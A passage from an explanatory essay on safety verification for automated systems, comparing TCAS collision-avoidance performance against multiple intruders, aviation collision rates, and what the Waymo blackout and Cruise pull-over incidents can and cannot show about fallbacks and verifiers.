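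With two equipped aircraft, near-collisions were 0.33% of the number without any system. With three, they were 7.2%, about 22 times as high. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of encounters, but the comparison suggests that a system can perform very well against one intruder and much less well against several.

Neither report measures how much evaluating intruders separately reduces safety, because that would require a joint solution, which was too large to compute. Both instead compare against TCAS, which also starts by treating each intruder separately.

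### Accident rates and the missing verifier

One accident can disprove the assumption that a fallback is always safe, but it can't establish a failure rate. Estimating a rate from Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings would also require the number of times a car stopped and waited. Even then, the blackout was a single event that affected the whole fleet, so the rate would be weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

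Aviation has better figures. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours. At about 75 million flight hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years. The rate has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970. Many experts attribute part of this drop to TCAS, but radar, air traffic control and pilot training also improved. Encounters with several intruders are rare, so the overall rate mostly reflects simpler encounters. There are far too few collisions to compare ways of combining advice, so the designers rely on simulation.

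Accidents also don't show whether a verifier would have helped. A verifier that relied on the Cruise car's classification of the crash as a side impact could have found the route to the outermost lane clear and certified the pull-over. It would have kept the car still if its model had allowed for a person under the car after any unexplained impact, but an engineer would have had to think of that possibility before the crash made it seem obvious.
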